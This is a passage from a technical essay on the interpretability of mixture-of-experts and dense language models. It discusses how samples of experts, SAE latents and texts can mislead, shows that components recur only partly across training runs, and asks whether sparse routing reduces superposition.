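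Similar results at different depths are one such reason. In layers 4, 30 and 46 of Qwen3-30B-A3B, Zhuo and colleagues found that 57.4, 62.1 and 56.7 per cent of latents had exactly one dominating expert. This is decent evidence that contributions are about as concentrated in the layers between. They also cite this similarity as their reason for labelling experts only in layer 30, which is a bigger inference, because contributions could be equally concentrated in two layers whose experts have quite different themes, or in a layer whose experts have no clear themes at all.

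### Three experts out of 6,144

Conclusions drawn from a uniform random sample of experts can be right about nearly every expert and still give a badly wrong picture of the model. In *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, Su, Li and colleagues (2025) removed three experts from Qwen3-30B-A3B, one from each of layers 1, 2 and 3 (numbers 68, 92 and 82 respectively). For comparison, they removed three experts at random, first from anywhere in the model and then from the same layers, and averaged five runs of each.

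| Experts removed | Average accuracy on nine benchmarks | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.22 | 89.61 | 8.70 |
| The three "super experts" | 55.00 | 42.38 | 59.86 |
| Three random experts | 70.36 | 89.84 | 8.71 |
| Three random experts from the same layers | 70.21 | 89.55 | 8.70 |

Average accuracy fell by 22 per cent of its original value and the mathematics score by 53 per cent. The damage was worse when the model had to reason at length before answering. On a set of 500 harder mathematics problems, its score fell from 88.0 to 1.4, and in nearly every case it repeated itself until it reached the output limit.

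The researchers trace the damage to the first token of the text:

1. The router gives these experts exceptionally large scores on the first token, whatever the text is about.
2. Their output matrices turn that token into a few enormous values. The largest values from the three experts are 744, 540 and 430, while the next expert in the model reaches only 63.5.
3. The layer adds these values to the residual stream, where they persist through almost all the later layers.
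4. In those layers, attention heads direct most of their attention to the first token, which researchers call an attention sink.

When Su and colleagues removed the three experts, the enormous values disappeared and attention to the first token fell by around 90 per cent. The first token often means very little, but they argue that this attention sink acts as a constant bias on attention and that the model depends on it.

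A random sample of 30 experts from this model would have only a 1.5 per cent chance of including any of the three. A researcher who removed the sampled experts one at a time would probably find that none mattered much and conclude that the model can do without any single expert. That conclusion would be right for at least 99 per cent of experts if the three are the only exceptions, but it would miss the three that the model needs in order to work.

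These three experts may not be the only exceptions. Su and colleagues looked for experts with extreme outputs in the layers where the enormous values form, so they could have missed experts that matter for some other reason. They also removed experts from anywhere in the model, but their five runs covered at most 15 different experts. Even if 15 different experts were removed without harm, the share of harmful removals could still be as high as about 18 per cent, which would be many more than three experts.

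Labelling the super experts wouldn't have revealed their importance either, because an accurate label such as "active on the first token" sounds trivial. Testing a sample of text positions can also miss them. Engmann and colleagues found little relation between routing statistics and the harm from removing experts at sampled positions. One of their models was DeepSeek-V2-Lite, in which Su and colleagues identify two super experts. These findings needn't conflict, because removing an expert at one position in the middle of a text leaves the attention sink in place.

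### How much of a layer one expert reproduces

The opposite mistake is to conclude that most of the model is unimportant because a result is concentrated in a few components. In *MoE Lens*, Chaudhari, Gulati and colleagues (2026) studied DeepSeekMoE, which selects six of 64 experts for each token, plus two "shared" experts that run on every token. They asked how closely the selected expert with the largest router weight could reproduce the combined output of all six.

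They compared two vectors using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles:

u + g₁E₁(x) and u + Σ gᵢEᵢ(x), summed over the six selected experts

Here u is the residual stream after attention, and expert 1 has the largest weight. The similarity reached 0.95 in some layers, and the researchers conclude that the other five experts contribute very little.

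The similarity is weak evidence for this because both vectors include u. Suppose u has a length of 10, and two updates each have a length of 2 and point at right angles to u and to each other. The updates have nothing in common, but after adding u to both, the cosine similarity is

100 / (100 + 4) ≈ 0.96

A residual stream 4.4 times as long as the updates is enough to produce 0.95 in this way. Comparing the expert outputs without u would show how much of the layer's own contribution the leading expert reproduces.

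A second, more persuasive result is that perplexity rose by only about 5 per cent when the model used one selected expert instead of six. (The paper plots normalised log perplexity, so it isn't clear whether the 5 per cent refers to perplexity or to its logarithm.) This suggests that the five lower-ranked experts add little on the texts tested. It doesn't show that the model would work with only one expert in total, because the shared experts presumably kept running.

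Still, a model may need many experts even if each token needs only one. For example, expert 1 might lead on code, expert 2 on French and expert 3 on arithmetic, and the model would need all three. Chaudhari and colleagues suggest that developers could run only the top expert and also prune inessential ones. Running only the top expert would save computation on each token, but pruning would be safe only if the same experts led on nearly all text, which the perplexity result doesn't test. They do find that a few experts receive over half of the routing decisions in each domain, much like the "standing committee" in other models, but an expert can be selected often without being the top expert.

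### Counting experts or weighting them

"Most" also depends on what the researcher counts. The figures below are for an imaginary layer of 64 experts.

| Group | Experts | Share of expert activity, by tokens | Share of output | Share of effect on loss | Good description available |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow specialists | 50 | 30% | 40% | 20% | Yes |
| Busy general experts | 10 | 65% | 45% | 30% | No |
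| Experts that matter mainly on first tokens | 4 | 5% | 15% | 50% | No |

Researchers could truthfully report that they can describe 78 per cent of the experts, 30 per cent of expert activity, 40 per cent of the output or 20 per cent of the effect on loss. The percentage of experts is the chance that a randomly chosen expert has a usable label. The percentage of activity is more relevant for monitoring the model, because it is the chance that researchers can describe an expert that is running at a given moment.

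Weighting by tokens gives little weight to what the super experts do on the first token, even though the model depends on it. In a text of 2,000 tokens, that token is 0.05 per cent of the text. Weighting by output size would probably give the super experts more weight, because their outputs on that token are so large, but a large output doesn't necessarily have a large effect.

Effect on loss comes closest to what people mean by "how the model works", but the effects of single experts don't add up. If either of two experts can do the same job, removing just one has no effect, so their separate effects add up to zero. Testing pairs would solve this particular problem, but Qwen3-30B-A3B has almost 19 million pairs of experts.

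Researchers can choose a sampling method to suit the quantity they want to estimate. To estimate the share of activity, they can draw tokens at random and pick one of the experts running on each, which makes busy experts proportionately more likely to be selected. For effects on loss, a sensible approach is the one auditors use when they check every large account and a sample of the small ones. Removing each of 6,144 experts in turn and measuring the loss on a modest amount of text requires no human reading. Researchers could then study all the experts with extreme effects and a random sample of the rest. This would probably have found the super experts even if nobody had suspected they existed.

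### How *Scaling Monosemanticity* sampled its features

The 2024 study of Claude 3 Sonnet is a useful example because Templeton and colleagues kept the first two kinds of claim apart. They began with four latents, for the Golden Gate Bridge, brain science, tourist attractions and transport infrastructure. Their stated goal was only to show that interpretable features exist, and they said the four were not representative.

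They then tested these four latents quite thoroughly. A language model rated about 1,000 activations of each on a scale from 0, for text unrelated to the latent's description, to 3, for text that the description clearly identified. Strong activations all matched their descriptions well, but weaker ones were less specific. For example, the bridge latent activated weakly for other San Francisco landmarks. When the researchers set this latent to ten times its highest normal value, the model began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge.

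For the broader claim, they drew 100 latents and 100 neurons at random. Claude 3 Opus explained each one and predicted its activations on new text, and its predictions were significantly better for the latents on average. This supports a comparison between typical latents and typical neurons. The sample would be too small for many conclusions about rare types, since a type that makes up 1 per cent of latents has a 37 per cent chance of being absent from 100 draws.

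The specificity ratings could reveal misses but not false alarms, because they covered only text on which a latent was active. Templeton and colleagues found false alarms much harder to measure because they had no unbiased way to generate text about a concept. They did check that the bridge latent responded to the opening of the Wikipedia article on the bridge in several languages.

These results were not evidence that the latents covered the model's computation, and the researchers didn't claim they were. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but they found latents for only about 60 per cent of them in the largest SAE. They thought they were probably "orders of magnitude short" of finding every feature. They estimated that finding all the features in every layer would take much more compute than training the model had.

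The missing latents were mostly for rare concepts. A chemical element, city, animal or food had about an even chance of having its own latent if its frequency in the text was slightly below 1/N, where N is the number of latents that weren't dead. The largest SAE had about 12 million live latents, so its threshold was slightly rarer than one token in 12 million. By the same rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need an SAE with about a billion live latents to have an even chance.

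An SAE may still represent a concept that has no latent of its own. For example, it could represent New York City by combining a latent for large cities that aren't capitals with one for New York State. But a random sample of latents can't show how well such combinations work, because it includes only concepts that have their own latents.

### Variance explained and loss recovered

Researchers usually measure an SAE's coverage in one of two ways. Variance explained compares the reconstruction error with the natural variation in the activations:

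variance explained = 1 − Σ‖a − â‖² / Σ‖a − ā‖²

where a is an activation, â is its reconstruction and ā is the average activation. All three SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet explained at least 65 per cent. Loss recovered measures the effect on the model's predictions when the reconstruction replaces the activation:

loss recovered = (L₀ − Lsae) / (L₀ − L)

Here L is the model's normal loss, Lsae is the loss with the reconstruction, and L₀ is the loss with the activation set to zero.

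Both measures can make an SAE look better than it is. Variance explained uses squared lengths, so a few very large activations can dominate it. If one activation in 100 is 100 times as far from the average as each of the others, an SAE that reproduces only that one explains 99 per cent of the variance. The super experts create such extreme values on the first token, so a researcher has to decide whether to include that token.

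Loss recovered makes a reconstruction look better than it is, because the baseline is setting the layer's activation to zero, which does so much damage. Suppose the normal loss is 2 nats, the loss with the SAE's reconstruction is 2.3, and the loss with zeros is 12. The SAE recovers 97 per cent of the loss, but perplexity still rises by 35 per cent. In the GPT-4 result, the reconstruction made the model perform like one trained with a tenth of the compute. That measure is easier to understand because it compares the damage with something that matters to developers.

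A high score on either measure also doesn't mean that people understand the part covered. A 34-million-latent SAE could reconstruct an activation perfectly even if nobody had examined most of its latents. And an SAE in the middle layer represents what the model has computed by that point, not how the attention and feed-forward sublayers computed it.

### What is in the unexplained remainder

A partial account of the model could still be a fair one if the unexplained part were random noise or more features of the familiar kind. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) examined the unexplained part in SAEs for two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 and for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. They calculated the error e = a − â for about 247,000 activations, used 150,000 of them to fit a linear map from a to e, and tested the map on the rest.

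The map predicted between 15 and 72 per cent of the variance in the error, depending on the SAE, and typically about half. Predictions of the error's squared length were better, often explaining over 90 per cent of its variance. So an SAE consistently misses particular directions rather than a random part of each activation, and its errors are larger on some tokens than on others.

Larger SAEs reconstructed the same tokens poorly as smaller ones did. Multiplying a small SAE's error on each token by a constant predicted a larger SAE's error well. An average of, say, 75 per cent of variance explained may therefore combine many tokens that the SAE reconstructs well with a minority that it doesn't, and sampling more latents at random won't show what happens on the poorly reconstructed tokens.

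Engels and colleagues then split the error into the part the linear map predicts and the part it doesn't. As the number of latents grew, the unpredicted part stayed about the same size in the middle layers they examined, provided the number active on each token stayed fixed. If this continues, larger SAEs will keep finding new features without reducing that part of the error. Gao and colleagues had already found that the error in their SAEs seemed to level off above zero, and suggested that activations might contain some dense structure that a few active latents can't represent.

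The second part also seems different in kind. An SAE trained on it reconstructed it less well than an SAE trained on the linear part, and its latents were harder to interpret. Yet this part raised the model's loss roughly in proportion to its size, so the model appears to use it. This is a good reason not to assume that the unexplained part resembles the explained part. SAEs may still be able to explain the remainder, because its constant size is an extrapolation from existing SAEs, and using the outputs of SAEs from earlier layers noticeably reduced this part of the error.

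### The text is also a sample

Every result about a component is also a result about the text that the researcher ran through the model. Adding more components doesn't make up for a narrow choice of text. If components and corpora each contribute independent variation, the variance of an average score is roughly

A/c + B/t

where A and B are the variances between components and between corpora, c is the number of components and t the number of corpora. Suppose both standard deviations are 0.1. With 30 components and three corpora, the average has a standard error of 0.061. Studying 300 components would reduce it only to 0.058, while using 12 corpora would reduce it to 0.034.

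Finding a component's rare uses takes a lot of text. A use that occurs independently, on average once per million tokens, has a 14 per cent chance of not appearing in a sample of 2 million tokens, and may appear only once or twice if it does. In practice, such uses cluster in particular documents, so the chance of missing them is higher.

Nobody can draw a random sample of the texts that a model will process because, unlike the model's experts, they aren't on any list. But researchers can check whether a result holds on very different collections of text. Su and colleagues found the same super experts using web pages, Wikipedia articles, Chinese exam questions, school mathematics and computer code, so the super experts probably don't depend on the choice of text. Templeton and colleagues trained their SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet only on text, yet the latents responded to relevant images. This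 is encouraging, but the training text also lacked conversations in the format that people use with Claude, which can leave an SAE without good latents for refusals.

Sensible exclusions can also remove something important. Engels and colleagues dropped the first 200 tokens of each passage because SAEs reconstruct early tokens more easily, and including them would have made the error look smaller than it is on typical tokens. Their results therefore don't cover the first token, where the super experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B have the effect that the model depends on.

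## Whether findings carry over to other training runs and models

Even a perfect account of every expert in OLMoE would describe only one training run. If the Allen Institute trained the model again with a different random seed, which sets the starting weights, the new model would probably perform about as well, but its experts might specialise differently. To support a claim about MoE models in general, researchers therefore need to sample multiple models as well as multiple experts.

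### What "the same component" means

To carry a finding over to another model, a researcher has to know which component there corresponds to the original. An expert's number doesn't show this, because the numbering is arbitrary. Swapping experts 5 and 9 in a layer, along with the parts of the router that score them, leaves the model's output unchanged, because the layer adds the experts' outputs and the order of a sum doesn't matter. There are about 10⁸⁹ equivalent ways to order 64 experts. The numbering of neurons within an expert, and of attention heads within a layer, is also arbitrary. Only the layer number is meaningful, because the layers run in sequence.

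*Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) proposes five "axes of correspondence" for comparing components. The idea comes from neurophysiology, where researchers classify cells by features such as gene expression, firing patterns and connections. The table applies the five axes to two imaginary experts that both seem to close brackets.

| Axis | Expert 12 in model A | Expert 40 in model B | Do they correspond? |
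|---|---|---|---|
| Function | Removing it leaves brackets open | Removing it leaves brackets open | Yes |
| Position | Layer 14 of 16 | Layer 28 of 32 | In relative depth only |
| Development | Starts promoting brackets after 5 billion training tokens | Starts after 60 billion | No |
| Relation to other components | Relies on an earlier head that finds the opening bracket | Works without such a head | No |
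| Configuration | Writes in the direction that model A uses to score closing brackets | Writes in the direction that model B uses for them | Yes |

Trott treats function as the minimum requirement for calling two components the same, and the other axes as extra information about how alike they are. That information can matter. A researcher who found that damaging the earlier head stops model A from closing brackets would be wrong to expect the same of model B, even though the two experts have the same function.

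Configuration is difficult to compare across training runs because nothing makes two runs use the same direction in the residual stream for the same thing. Comparing the experts' raw weights would therefore show little. The table instead compares each expert's output with the directions its own model uses to score tokens.

### When and where previous-token heads appear

Trott tested position and development on a very simple component, the attention head that looks at the previous token. The test covered Pythia models with 14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, and nine seeds of each. Trott scored every head by the average attention it pays from each token to the one before:

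R = (1/(n − 1)) Σ A(i, i − 1), summed over i = 2, …, n

A(i, j) is the share of attention from token i to token j, and n is the number of tokens in the sentence. The sentences came from ten English stories. Trott repeated the measurement at 16 training checkpoints and tracked the highest score in each model.

At all four model sizes, the highest score began to climb at around 1,000 training steps, after about 2 billion tokens. A single curve fitted to all 36 models explained 95 per cent of the variance. The individual models' curves correlated at 0.99 on average between seeds of the same size and 0.95 between sizes. Larger models started slightly earlier, climbed more steeply and reached a higher peak. The coefficients on the logarithm of model size were −0.18 for onset, 0.01 for slope and 0.07 for peak, all statistically significant.

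The shared upward trend alone does not explain these high correlations. If one model's score jumped from zero to its maximum after the 11th checkpoint and another's after the 12th, their correlation would be only 0.86. Real curves rise gradually, so a short delay would lower it less. However, Pythia's early checkpoints are at steps 256, 512 and 1,000, so two heads that seem to appear together could differ in timing by a factor of nearly two. The models also share their training data, which may help to synchronise them.

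The heads' positions were less consistent. In the smallest model, the heads appeared in layer 3 with some seeds and in layer 4 with others. Positions agreed little across model sizes, beyond a tendency to peak in the middle layers. The developmental results held when Trott used a different measure of attention, but the positional results did not.

Trott accepts that these heads are an easy case, and replies that researchers should start with one, since generalisation would look hopeless if it failed here. That is reasonable, but success with them is weak evidence that more complicated components would generalise. Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, studied heads that seem to help with ambiguous words and found similar developmental trajectories in the 14-million and 410-million-parameter models. Trott's own test also covers only what the heads attend to. It doesn't test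 the function axis, which is whether they have the same effect on the models' predictions.

### Matching heads across many training runs

Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, compared all of a model's heads, not just one kind. They trained small GPT-style models in 26 configurations, with 50 seeds for each of the smaller ones and five for each version of GPT-2 small. For each head in one model, they

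1. recorded its attention pattern on a fixed set of prompts;
2. calculated the cosine similarity between this pattern and that of every head in the same layer of another model;
3. kept the best match;
4. averaged the best matches over all the other models.

In a model with eight layers, the average score was about 1.0 in the first layer, fell to 0.70 in the fifth, and rose again towards the end. Letting heads match with heads in any layer raised the scores only slightly, and the best match was still usually at a similar depth. The dip in the middle was larger in deeper models and on longer prompts.

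Bali and colleagues also found that heads in early and late layers resemble one another more than those in the middle do, which may partly explain the early layers' high score. If all eight heads in a layer attended mainly to the first token, each would have an excellent match in every other model, but any other head in the layer would match just as well. A fairer score would subtract a head's similarity to the other heads in its own layer. The middle layers might then prove no less stable than the others.

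In the deeper layers, unstable heads tended to matter more to the model than stable ones, so the heads most worth explaining may be the least likely to recur. Adding weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero during training, made heads much more stable. Whether a finding carries over may therefore depend partly on training choices that case studies seldom mention.

### How few neurons recur

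Neurons recur much less often than these heads seem to. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) compared five GPT-2 models trained from different random seeds. They ran 100 million tokens through each model and, for every neuron in one, found the neuron in each of the others with the most closely correlated activations.

The best of nearly 100,000 candidates will show some correlation by chance, so Gurnee and colleagues repeated the search with random mixtures of the neurons in each layer and subtracted the correlation they found. If a neuron's best matches averaged 0.80 and its best random mixtures averaged 0.25, its excess correlation would be 0.55. They called a neuron universal if its excess correlation was above 0.5, although they say there is no principled threshold.

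In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (about 1.3 per cent) passed the test for recurring across seeds. About 1.3 per cent also passed in Pythia-160M, and 4.2 per cent in GPT-2 small. A different seed is about the smallest change a developer can make to a model, so presumably even fewer neurons would recur if the data or architecture changed.

The universal neurons were unusually easy to interpret. Many were active on one particular word or word fragment, and 18 of the 26 letters of the alphabet had their own universal neuron. Others responded to commas in the previous token, the current token's position in the text, grammatical features such as negation, or subjects such as medicine. So the chance that a published case study of a clear, simple neuron applies to another training run may be well above 1 per cent.

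*Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, a 2025 follow-up that also used five versions of the model, found that removing universal neurons significantly increased the loss. These neurons appeared early in training, and over 80 per cent remained universal at later checkpoints.

Patterns across many neurons carried over better than individual neurons did. In all five versions of GPT-2 medium, neurons that promote a coherent set of tokens, such as single-digit numbers, became more common after the middle layers. Near the final layers, neurons that suppress such sets were more common. Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters showed largely the same pattern. A researcher could therefore predict what kinds of neurons would be common in the late layers of a similar new model fairly reliably, even without being able to predict any individual neuron.

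### Two autoencoders, one model

Results from sparse autoencoders (SAEs) can fail to carry over even when the language model stays the same. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs on the output of one feed-forward sublayer of Pythia-160M. Both had 32,768 latents and were trained on the same data in the same order, differing only in their random starting weights.

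The latents of an SAE have no natural order either, so the researchers used an algorithm that matches the latents of two SAEs one to one and maximises the total similarity of the pairs. They ran it once on the encoder directions and once on the decoder directions. A latent counted as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. Only 42 per cent of the latents were shared. For SAEs with 131,000 latents on Meta's Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30 per cent.

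Many of the unshared latents had good descriptions. For example, one was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 on a detection test. The latent paired with it in the other SAE had a cosine similarity to it of only 0.10 and was active on characters inside longer words. So a latent can have a clear description that predicts its activity well and still be missing from an SAE trained in the same way.

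When Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs, about 35 per cent of one SAE's latents were missing from all the others. This rules out the simplest explanation for the partial overlap between SAEs, that each finds a random subset of a long, fixed list of features in the model. Two SAEs shared 42 per cent of their latents, which would fit a list of 78,000 features if each SAE found 32,768 of them at random. But then only 0.58⁸, or 1.3 per cent, of one SAE's latents should be missing from the other eight. A fixed list could still explain the overlap if some features were much harder to find than others.

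The other explanation is that there are several equally good ways to divide up the same activations. *From Approximation to Emergence*, a 2026 work on the theory of deep learning, points out that if two features always occur together, an SAE trained only to reconstruct activations can't reliably separate them. Suppose the features have directions u and v and are always equally strong. Their combined contribution to the activations is then always a multiple of u + v, so the SAE could learn one latent for the sum, or two latents for any pair of directions that add up to it, and the data doesn't favour u and v over the alternatives.

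This is why it is risky to call a latent a part of the model in the way that an expert is. With a different random seed, the SAE might not have learned that latent. The latent can still describe something real. If it is active only in binary searches, the model's activations carry information about binary searches, and an intervention can test whether the model uses that information. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating an SAE as a useful way of dividing up the activations.

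The result also matters for the expert studies, because Lasy and colleagues and Zhuo and colleagues both describe experts through TopK SAEs. Paulo and Belrose found these to be less consistent across seeds than an older type that penalises large activations. Earlier studies of smaller SAEs of the older type had reported that over 90 per cent of latents were shared across seeds. Averages over thousands of latents, such as the 10.8 groups per expert in OLMoE, may well stay about the same with a different seed. The description of a single expert is more likely to change. Retraining the SAE a few times would show whether expert 72 in Qwen3-30B-A3B still appears to combine algorithms with exercise and health.

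### Transformers and state-space models

All the comparisons so far are between transformers, which rely on attention. State-space models such as Mamba instead keep a fixed-size state and update it at each token. Mamba also has a short convolution, which mixes each token with the few before it.

In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) compared Pythia-160M with a Mamba model of similar size that uses the same tokenizer and was also trained on the Pile. They trained an SAE after every layer of each model. For each Pythia latent, they found the Mamba latent whose activation correlated with it most closely over a million tokens. They repeated the comparison with a Pythia model trained from another seed, and with a second set of SAEs for the original Pythia model.

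| Pythia latents compared with | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| New SAEs on the same model | 0.81 |
| SAEs on Pythia with a different seed | 0.76 |
| SAEs on Mamba | 0.74 |

The comparison with the same model matters most because it shows that training new SAEs accounts for 0.19 of the shortfall from a perfect correlation. A new seed adds 0.05 to the shortfall, and the change of architecture adds only 0.02 more. Without the first two rows, a reader might have attributed the whole shortfall to the architecture. When the researchers compared neurons directly instead of latents, they found almost no similarity between the two models.

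These figures look much better than Paulo and Belrose's 42 per cent, but the tests differ. Taking the best correlation for each latent allows many latents to share one partner, and it involves far more candidates. Mamba has twice as many layers as Pythia, so it had 589,824 candidate latents, compared with 294,912 in the other Pythia model, which may have raised Mamba's result slightly. The SAEs were also of the older, more consistent type.

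A more serious doubt concerns what the matching latents represent. Wang, Ge and colleagues found that latents in pairs with correlations near 1 were mostly very simple, such as those for one word, suffix or punctuation mark. More complex latents usually had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8, even when both latents in a pair seemed to have the same theme. Heap and colleagues' experiments suggest that SAEs find many single-word latents even in transformers with random weights. Two models that read the same text through the same tokenizer would therefore share such latents whether or not they had learned similar computations. Repeating the comparison with a randomised Pythia model would show how much of the 0.74 comes from the text alone.

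The study's second comparison is better evidence of a shared mechanism, though on a narrower point. When a text contains A followed by B, and A appears again, language models tend to predict B. Transformers do this with two attention heads. A previous-token head stores information about A at B's position, and an "induction head" at the second A retrieves it and makes the model more likely to predict B. The researchers replaced parts of Mamba's computation one at a time and found that its convolution combines A and B, and that the running state in layer 17 carries the result forward to the second A.

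The two models therefore seem to follow the same steps with different parts. However, Mamba combines the pair at the token after B, where a transformer would use B itself, and the researchers don't know why. In Trott's terms, the function corresponds and the relations between the parts roughly correspond, but a search for an induction head in Mamba would not find one. The researchers compared the circuits by inspection and did not measure how similar they are.

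### Convergence or many solutions

The universality hypothesis is the idea that different networks learn similar features and circuits. Chris Olah and colleagues pointed out in 2020 that it affects how the whole field should work. If it were true in a strong form, researchers could compile something like a periodic table of features and use it to look up the contents of each new model. If it were mostly false, they would have to concentrate on a few important models and hope that those didn't change every year.

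One argument for convergence is that language models all face much the same task, and some methods are so useful that almost any training run should find them. Trott notes that induction heads, for example, recur across models in their function, timing, relative position and relation to previous-token heads. Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 that models become more alike as they grow and train on more data. Trott's results partly fit this, since the timing of previous-token heads matched more closely between larger models.

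The argument for many solutions is that training rewards good predictions regardless of how a network produces them. Méloux and colleagues found 85 perfect circuits for XOR in one tiny network, and Gurnee and colleagues cite work showing that small networks can learn different algorithms for the same task. Biological networks also produce similar activity from quite different connections.

Some results suggest that larger networks have less in common. Attention heads in the middle layers were less stable in deeper models, and larger SAEs shared a smaller proportion of their latents. GPT-2 medium had a smaller proportion of universal neurons than GPT-2 small, but this is weak evidence about size, because Pythia-160M is close in size to GPT-2 small and its proportion was as low as GPT-2 medium's.

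The two sides are partly talking about different things. Gurnee and colleagues distinguish between models that produce the same outputs, follow the same steps, contain the same information, or have individual parts that do the same job. Two networks could represent the same information in the same plane, one with neurons pointing north and east and the other with neurons pointing north-east and north-west. Their neurons would not match, but each network's activations could be calculated from the other's. This fits Bali and colleagues' finding that the residual stream was much more stable across seeds than the heads that write to it.

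On this evidence, a claim about experts should be more likely to carry over the less it depends on a particular part of the model. "Expert 17 in layer 15 closes LaTeX brackets" is true of OLMoE at most. Some late expert in another model may plausibly do the same, if that model trained on enough LaTeX. A pattern across many experts, such as late layers promoting narrower sets of tokens, seems more likely to carry over. A few individual experts may also recur because models depend heavily on their function, like the "super experts" that Su and colleagues found in both Qwen3-30B-A3B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite.

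This ranking relies mostly on dense models. One study that covers experts, *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures* (2025), presents an algorithm for reordering the parts of one MoE model to line up with those of another, independently trained one. The aim is to find pairs of models whose weights can be blended in any proportion while the loss stays low. Without reordering, blending would normally fail because it would mix unrelated experts. A successful blend suggests the two models have a similar overall organisation, but it is weaker evidence that each matched pair of experts has the same role, since a model can often lose an expert with little effect on the loss.

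Comparing the published expert studies can't show how much the random seed affects experts, because researchers have studied only one training run each of OLMoE, Qwen3-30B-A3B and gpt-oss-20b. These models also differ in training data, number of experts, routing and developer, and any of these could explain differences in how their experts behave. Trott similarly argues that released models are not a representative sample of possible models, because companies and laboratories build them for their own purposes.

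According to Sharkey and colleagues, the vast majority of interpretability research up to early 2025 covered three families of models: convolutional image networks, BERT-style text models and GPT-style text models. They distinguish between whether methods transfer to a new architecture and whether conclusions do. Some methods developed for transformers also work on state-space models, but the findings may not be the same.

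Automation could make it less important whether conclusions transfer between models. If software can label every expert in a new model within a few days, nobody needs to assume that OLMoE's labels apply to it. Trott replies that researchers would still need a way to describe how models resemble one another and differ. Transfer also matters in practice because trust in an automated method depends on the models on which people have checked it.

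Researchers could test directly whether experts recur across training runs, using fairly little compute. They could train a small MoE model from ten seeds, run the same text through all ten, and match experts by when they run and what they promote. Comparing each match with the best match among random mixtures of experts, as Gurnee and colleagues did for neurons, would show how many experts recur. Adding a few runs with different data or a different number of experts would show which of these changes matters more than the seed.

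## Whether sparse networks are easier to interpret than dense ones

Herbst and colleagues argue that sparse routing itself makes neurons easier to interpret. This might hold across models, even though an expert's role in one model may not recur in another. If they are right, models should become easier to interpret as developers add experts and run a smaller share of them on each token. They even suggest that the next generation of models may be "inherently transparent by design".

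### From sparse routing to legible neurons

The argument has three steps:

1. The router sends each expert only some of the tokens, so an expert meets fewer features than a dense layer does.
2. An expert with fewer features to represent has less need to store them in superposition.
3. With less superposition, more neurons respond to a single concept.

The first step works only if the router sorts tokens by their features. An OLMoE expert runs on about one token in eight, but if those tokens were chosen at random, they would still contain nearly every feature.

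Even good sorting may not be enough for the second step. Suppose text has 64,000 features, and the router sends every token with a given feature to the same eight of OLMoE's 64 experts. Each expert then receives 8,000 features and has 1,024 neurons, or 7.8 features per neuron. A dense layer of OLMo-1B has 8,192 neurons for all 64,000 features, which is also 7.8 per neuron, so routing alone doesn't lower the ratio. The ratio falls if the eight experts divide their shared features, so that each feature needs neurons in only one of them. Each expert then has 1,000 features to represent, or about one per neuron. Training may well favour this division, since eight copies of the same neuron would be wasteful, but the router doesn't guarantee it.

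The third step can fail because superposition isn't the only cause of polysemantic neurons. Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents two features in the directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). The directions are at right angles, so the features don't interfere and there is no superposition. But each neuron still responds to both features.

### Toy models with experts

In *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025) tested the second step in very small networks. (Chaudhari also led the *MoE Lens* study of DeepSeekMoE.) They reason that superposition is useful because a dense layer runs every neuron on every token, even though each feature is rare. An MoE model reduces this mismatch by skipping neurons that aren't needed, and a feature in one expert shares space only with the other features in that expert.

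The input to each toy network is a list of numbers, one per feature. Each number is zero with a fixed probability and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. An expert compresses the list x to a shorter list h of m numbers and then tries to rebuild it:

h = Wx, x̂ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. A router picks k experts, and the network's output is a weighted average of their reconstructions. The dense model is a single, larger expert.

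For the dense model, the measure of superposition is ‖W‖²/m, where ‖W‖² is the sum of the squared entries of W. A fully represented feature adds about 1 to this sum and an ignored one adds nothing, so the result is roughly the number of features per dimension. A value above 1 indicates superposition. For an MoE model, the measure is

(1/k) Σ pₑ ‖Wₑ‖²/m, summed over the experts e

The main comparison had 100 equally important features and four models with the same total number of parameters:

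| Experts | Dimensions per expert | Active experts | Routing sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (dense) | 20 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 5 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 2 | 2 | 0.2 |
| 20 | 1 | 5 | 0.25 |

The dense model had the most superposition, and the amount fell as the number of experts rose. But routing sparsity was almost the same in the three MoE models, so it can't explain the differences between them.

The measure may explain some of those differences. Chaudhari and colleagues describe pₑ both as the probability that the router uses expert e and as the expert's average weight after routing. The selected experts' weights sum to one, so if the calculation used weights, dividing by k would lower the result for models with more active experts. Experts with two features per dimension would score 2, 1 and 0.4 when k is 1, 2 and 5, so the models would rank in the same order as in the published result. The comparison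 between the dense model and the four-expert model avoids this problem because k is 1 in both.

A second experiment did vary routing sparsity, by adding experts while keeping one active. Superposition again tended to fall, but each new expert also added dimensions, so the models with sparser routing had more room for features in total.

In the main comparison, the dense model had a lower reconstruction loss than every MoE model, although the gap shrank as the number of experts grew. One would expect this if the MoE models avoid superposition partly by leaving features out. In a smaller example with 20 features and six dimensions in total, the dense model represented ten features and the MoE model eight. The comparison puts MoE models at something of a disadvantage, since developers choose them to get more total parameters for the same computation.

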